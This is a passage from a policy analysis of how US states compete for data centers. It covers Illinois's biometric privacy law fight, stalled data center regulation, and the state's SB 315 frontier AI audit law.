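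Wisconsin had a simpler way to protect itself. In 2017 it offered Foxconn about $3 billion for a factory with up to 13,000 jobs, but it would pay most of the money only as the jobs were created. Most of them weren't, and in 2021 the state cut the deal to $80 million. Microsoft is now building Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest data center planned in the United States, on land that local governments had assembled for Foxconn.

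States can also agree to stop bidding against each other. Kansas and Missouri spent years paying companies to move jobs across the state line within the Kansas City area. In 2019, Missouri passed a law and the governor of Kansas signed an order to end subsidies for such moves. Each state could still pay for new jobs, and the agreement did not end all competition between them. In 2024, Kansas lawmakers offered to help pay for new stadiums for Kansas City's football and baseball teams, which both played in Missouri, and the football team accepted in 2025.

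A truce over data centers would be harder to arrange than the one between the two Kansas City governments, which only had to watch each other. A company can choose among dozens of states, and any one of them could gain by staying out of the truce.

A state could also make a tax break depend on AI safety, for example by exempting chips from sales tax only if an independent auditor has checked the developer that uses them. It is unclear whether any state has proposed this. The exemption is worth hundreds of times more than the largest fine under New York's law, so the condition could be powerful. Permits would be less suitable because an environmental agency can normally consider only matters such as air and water.

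The company that receives the tax break is often not the one that trains the model. Amazon owns New Carlisle and Oracle owns Stargate Abilene, so Indiana or Texas would have to hold the owner responsible for its tenant's conduct. Such a condition on the tax break would also work best in states with many large AI data centers. New York has hardly any, so it would have to let companies build them first.

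## Illinois: data centers, a privacy law and a safety audit law

The data center industry warned Illinois lawmakers that the state would keep losing projects unless they loosened the 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). This is the most direct known attempt to use data center siting against a state technology law. The legislature also passed SB 315, the first state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier AI developers, but no company appears to have made a similar threat over it.

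### What the privacy law requires

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay with a fingerprint and had stored thousands of prints. Because people can't replace a stolen fingerprint the way they can a card number, the law requires a private company to get informed consent before it collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of the eye, hand or face, and forbids the company to sell the data. Ferrero's *Identifiable to Whom?* recounts that the first lawsuits under the law came only in 2015, but that people have filed several thousand since 2018.

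These lawsuits were attractive because people can claim the law's fixed damages, which start at $1,000 per violation, even if they suffered no harm beyond the violation itself. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers who had scanned their fingers on the job.

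In 2024, the legislature stopped damages from multiplying with each scan. A worker who scanned a finger 500 times in a year could previously have claimed up to $500,000 for negligence. Now the worker can claim $1,000 for the collection, and perhaps a second sum if the employer passed the scan to another company without consent. The law still exposes companies to large class actions. *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit* (Bilyk, 2026) reported in October that potentially thousands of truck drivers could go ahead with a case against Union Pacific, a railroad headquartered in Nebraska.

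### Whether building in Indiana would reduce the liability

BIPA applies when the relevant events happen "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, a test that courts borrowed from an insurance case, *Avery v. State Farm* (2005). Judges consider where the person was, where the company made the scan, and where it should have asked for consent.

Facebook argued that it had scanned users' faces on servers outside Illinois. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the servers' location did not settle the matter, partly because a state without servers could otherwise hardly protect its residents online. Facebook later settled for $650 million, more than three-quarters of the $842 million that Meta, Google and TikTok's parent have paid since 2020. All three companies paid over apps that Illinois residents used, so putting a data center in Indiana would not have helped them avoid the payments.

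Location mattered more in two lawsuits against Microsoft and Amazon over a collection of face images used in facial recognition research. The plaintiffs lived in Illinois, but the companies' employees had downloaded and examined the images in other states. A federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies in 2022. A company that trains AI on strangers' faces may therefore have a better defense if it does the work outside Illinois.

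A data center operator has a different worry, that storing data in Illinois could expose it to BIPA claims from people in other states. Suppose an Ohio company stores its Ohio employees' fingerprints with a cloud provider. If the provider keeps them in Aurora, a Chicago suburb, instead of in Indiana, the data has a connection to Illinois and the employees could at least argue that BIPA protects them. A court might well reject that argument, because almost everything else happened in Ohio, but the provider would still have to pay lawyers to contest it.

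In the earlier model's terms, s is above zero for BIPA and close to zero for the safety laws. The industry's complaint therefore has some basis, but the risk is much smaller than the $842 million in settlements suggests.

### The industry's case and the other explanations

In February 2026, Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition said Illinois was "not even in the running" for billions of dollars of investment. The Real Deal reported that Indiana had 37 large projects planned or under construction, compared with five in Illinois through 2032. The Real Deal's *Data center boom hits privacy wall in Illinois* quotes a broker at the property company JLL as saying that "north of $100 billion" of very large campuses had gone to Indiana, Wisconsin, Iowa and Michigan instead. Chicago had fallen to seventh among North American data center markets, from second or third before 2022.

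Neither article names a company that says it would have chosen Illinois under a different privacy law. The timing also weakens the industry's case, since Chicago kept its high rank through several years of heavy BIPA litigation and did not regain it after the 2024 amendment. Facebook announced an $800 million data center in DeKalb in June 2020, while it was settling its BIPA case.

Texas also has a biometric privacy law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, but Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion, far more than the three companies have paid in Illinois. Texas nevertheless has more of the large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks than any other state. A smaller operator may still worry more about lawsuits from thousands of private plaintiffs than about a lawsuit from an attorney general.

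Trial lawyers point out that Illinois already has plenty of data centers. It had 108 of all sizes, nearly twice as many as Indiana and Wisconsin combined. This is weak evidence about AI, because most are shared buildings near Chicago and many are older than the lawsuits. But Illinois leads in shared data centers, and BIPA should worry their owners at least as much as the owners of training centers, because shared buildings hold data that other companies have collected from the public.

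Other causes could explain much of the gap with Indiana:

- **Power.** Developers and unions describe Illinois's electricity supply as ample. Three state agencies were less confident and concluded in a December 2025 report that the state could face shortages and higher prices, according to Capitol News Illinois, a nonprofit news service. Some projects in DeKalb County are on hold because of power constraints and legal uncertainty.
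- **Land and neighbors.** Large sites are easier to find in rural Indiana than in Chicago's suburbs. Aurora temporarily banned new data centers after complaints about noise, and Naperville's council rejected one in January 2026.
- **Taxes.** Illinois has exempted data centers from sales tax since 2019, and at least 27 had received incentives worth an estimated $983 million by 2024, Capitol News Illinois reported. But an Illinois exemption lasts up to 20 years, while Indiana's can last 50 for the largest projects.

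Developers are still planning large data centers in Illinois. Prairie Rivers Network's *the illinois legislature chooses data centers over you* (2026) counts more than 4,500 MW of very large projects that won approval in the state in the first half of 2026. At Bernstein's price of $35 billion per gigawatt, they would cost about $158 billion to build, more than the industry says Illinois has lost. The two figures may not count the same things, and approval doesn't guarantee construction. The group opposes these projects, so it has reason to stress their size. Still, Miller's *Local data center debates continue as state legislation stalls* (2026) describes a 1.8-gigawatt data center planned for Joliet, southwest of Chicago, whose developer evidently considers BIPA tolerable.

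BIPA may well have tipped some close decisions, particularly for companies that rent out storage, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for most of the gap between 37 projects and five.

### Construction unions take up the warning

The construction unions made the industry's argument, and they had more political influence than the companies because few Illinois Democrats want to be seen helping Amazon or Meta. Don Finn of Local 134 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers said data centers were nearly half his members' workload, and that Chicago should have 20 or 30 tower cranes at work instead of a handful. The state AFL-CIO, the main union federation, also backed a change to the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Operating Engineers Local 150, whose members run heavy construction equipment, argued that the law was sending projects to states with weaker labor and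 environmental standards.

Unions can apply pressure by withholding support for other bills, even though they can't withhold a data center. Rich Miller, who writes the Illinois politics newsletter Capitol Fax, described an example in *BIPA may snag energy omnibus* (2025). A large energy bill had failed that spring partly because organized labor stayed neutral, and Democrats needed the unions' help to pass it in the fall. According to Miller, negotiators discussed giving data centers relief from BIPA in return for reforms such as disclosure of their water and electricity use. Some unions were supposed to win over the Illinois Trial Lawyers Association, another important ally of the Democrats. Lawmakers passed an energy bill that October without changing BIPA.

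The trial lawyers had a financial interest in keeping the lawsuits. Their association called BIPA "the firewall that protects Illinois workers and consumers." The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois, which had no such interest, argued that collecting someone's face scan or fingerprint without permission is itself a harm. Environmental groups were fighting the industry mainly over electricity, water and diesel generators, so they had little reason to help it change BIPA.

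### Three ways to change the law

By August 2026 the debate had narrowed to three proposals, according to the Illinois State Association of Counties' *BIPA Changes Emerge as Key Issue in Illinois Data Center Debate* (2026).

| Proposal | What would change | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Protect passive storage | A data center would not be liable for biometric data that its customers store or send through it | A key House chair called it more workable |
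| Relax the rules for AI modeling | Companies could use biometric data for AI under an exception or looser standard; employers would still need workers' consent | The same chair was open to negotiation |
| Focus on misuse | Enforcement would concentrate on leaks and actual misuse, not on collection without consent | The same chair doubted that lawmakers would accept large cuts in protection |

The storage proposal fits the industry's complaint best. A data center operator may not know that a customer's files contain fingerprints, and it has no way to ask the people they came from for consent. The customer that collected the prints would presumably remain liable, so those people would lose little. Some participants told Miller that BIPA already protects data centers in this situation, but the companies didn't want to test that in court.

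An AI exemption would matter more to both large developers and the public. State senator Bill Cunningham, who had steered the 2024 amendment, told reporters that a clarification was possible but that an AI exemption was "a much heavier lift." Privacy advocates worried that an exemption written for today's AI could cover far more as the technology spreads. Courts may also be giving developers part of what they want. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court rejected a claim because Meta's record of a man's face could not identify him and could reveal at most his age and gender. Ferrero warns that some lower courts have since read the law even more narrowly, asking whether the company that collected the data could itself identify the person.

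The misuse proposal goes well beyond data centers. The big settlements came from companies that had allegedly collected data without consent, rather than from leaks, so this change would have helped Meta and Google most in their most expensive cases. The proposal did not require any company to build in Illinois in return, so they could have accepted the benefit and kept building in Indiana.

### How the data center bill stalled

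While the industry was asking for relief, environmental groups and Democratic lawmakers proposed heavier regulation in the POWER Act (Protecting Our Water, Energy and Ratepayers), introduced in February 2026. It would require data centers to get at least 80% of their noninterruptible power supply from renewables, batteries and reduced demand, according to Tomich (2026), in *Illinois coalition proposes ambitious data center regulations*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB4016* (2026) would also ban nondisclosure agreements, require companies to negotiate benefits with local communities, and charge annual fees based on a site's peak demand. As introduced, it dealt with environmental and energy law, so any change to BIPA would have had to be added during the negotiations.

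The Daily Yonder's *Illinois is 'not quite ready' to pass data center regulations* (2026) reported that seven in ten residents supported the bill, but the spring session ended without a vote on it. Governor JB Pritzker had also asked for a two-year suspension of data center tax incentives. House Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch said support for a pause "wasn't even close in my caucus," according to Miller's *You can't make a data centers deal if nobody is talking* (2026). Pritzker then ordered a pause himself on June 5. "Data centers are asking just too much for too little in return," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026).

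That order suggests the siting threat was weak. Pritzker was willing to give up some data centers to get better terms on electricity and water, and the exemption he paused was worth far more to a new project than relief from BIPA was likely to be. The unions had more to lose, and a coalition of them opposed the pause.

Legislators returned in November for their veto session, a short sitting in which they can also pass new bills. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Data center inaction* that talks on the POWER Act had broken down by December 2 and that environmental groups called for a moratorium instead. One of the act's sponsors had introduced a shorter bill, which environmental advocates dismissed as "skinny."

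It is unclear whether the privacy law contributed to the breakdown. Miller (2026), in *Bears get stadium bill, data centers avoid regulation*, blames disagreement between the unions and environmental groups and doesn't mention BIPA. Labor's own proposal that summer included a change to BIPA, so negotiators probably discussed it at some stage. But the two sides had other disagreements that could explain the breakdown, including over whether to allow new data centers at all.

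*Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) describes January's lame duck session, held just before newly elected legislators take office, as the last chance to pass the bill. Passing it may be easier then because, from January 1, a bill that takes effect immediately needs only a simple majority instead of the three-fifths needed in the fall. A BIPA amendment could still become part of a deal. So far, the industry's warnings have led to serious discussion of the storage problem but have not changed the law.

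### The football team that threatened to leave

A different threat succeeded in the same two-week session. The Chicago Bears football team had been considering a move to Indiana, whose legislature offered about $1 billion in public money for a stadium. Pritzker's advisers had said for years that their polls showed any financial help for the team would be politically disastrous. Illinois legislators still passed a stadium bill by large majorities in both chambers.

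The comparison is loose because the Bears wanted help with a stadium, not relief from a law. But their threat was far easier to believe than the Data Center Coalition's. The Bears were a single team with a competing offer from a named state, and they told legislators which bill they would accept. The coalition could not offer a particular building in return for amending BIPA. Helping the Bears was also unpopular, so public opposition alone doesn't explain the difference. One House member who voted against the stadium said she had received about one email asking her to save the team and hundreds about other matters, including data centers' use of water.

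### The safety law that met no siting threat

SB 315 passed the House 110 to 0, and only five senators voted against it. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, a month after he paused the tax incentives. OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected to the audits. Its representative told a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards for AI safety exist. The complaint is reasonable, since accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but specialists still disagree about how to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. TechNet's quoted objection included no warning about lost offices or data centers.

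Companies almost certainly knew they could threaten to build elsewhere, because the Data Center Coalition, to which Google belongs, was making that threat over BIPA to the same legislators in the same months. Private threats over the safety audit law can't be ruled out, but the unanimous House vote shows no sign of them.

Cost is the simplest explanation. The largest fine for a first violation of SB 315 is $1 million, compared with the $842 million in BIPA settlements, and only the attorney general can sue under SB 315. Developers must also pay for the audits and share the state's cost of running the program. If those expenses came to $5 million a year (an invented figure), they would equal 1% of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers and a much smaller share for the largest. Moving would not reduce any of these costs for a company that kept offering its models in Illinois.

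OpenAI also had a positive reason to support the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told senators in April that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel" if they aligned their rules. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Once California and New York had passed similar laws, a company that wanted uniform rules had more to gain by keeping Illinois's rules close to theirs than by fighting the bill. The audit requirement is the main exception to that uniformity, and both developers accepted it.

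The law was probably easier to accept because some of its duties start late. Levi and colleagues note that developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 1, 2028, almost 18 months after the signing. A developer that dislikes these duties can spend that time asking Illinois for changes or Congress for a federal law, and may never have to pay for an audit. It therefore had little reason in 2026 to threaten to cancel a data center over the law.

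The companies may also have supported SB 315 because it requires less than its reputation suggests. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a developer could do everything in its framework and still release a risky model. Wisor wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release. Such evaluations would cost developers far more than a compliance audit, especially if they delayed a product, and developers might oppose them much more strongly.
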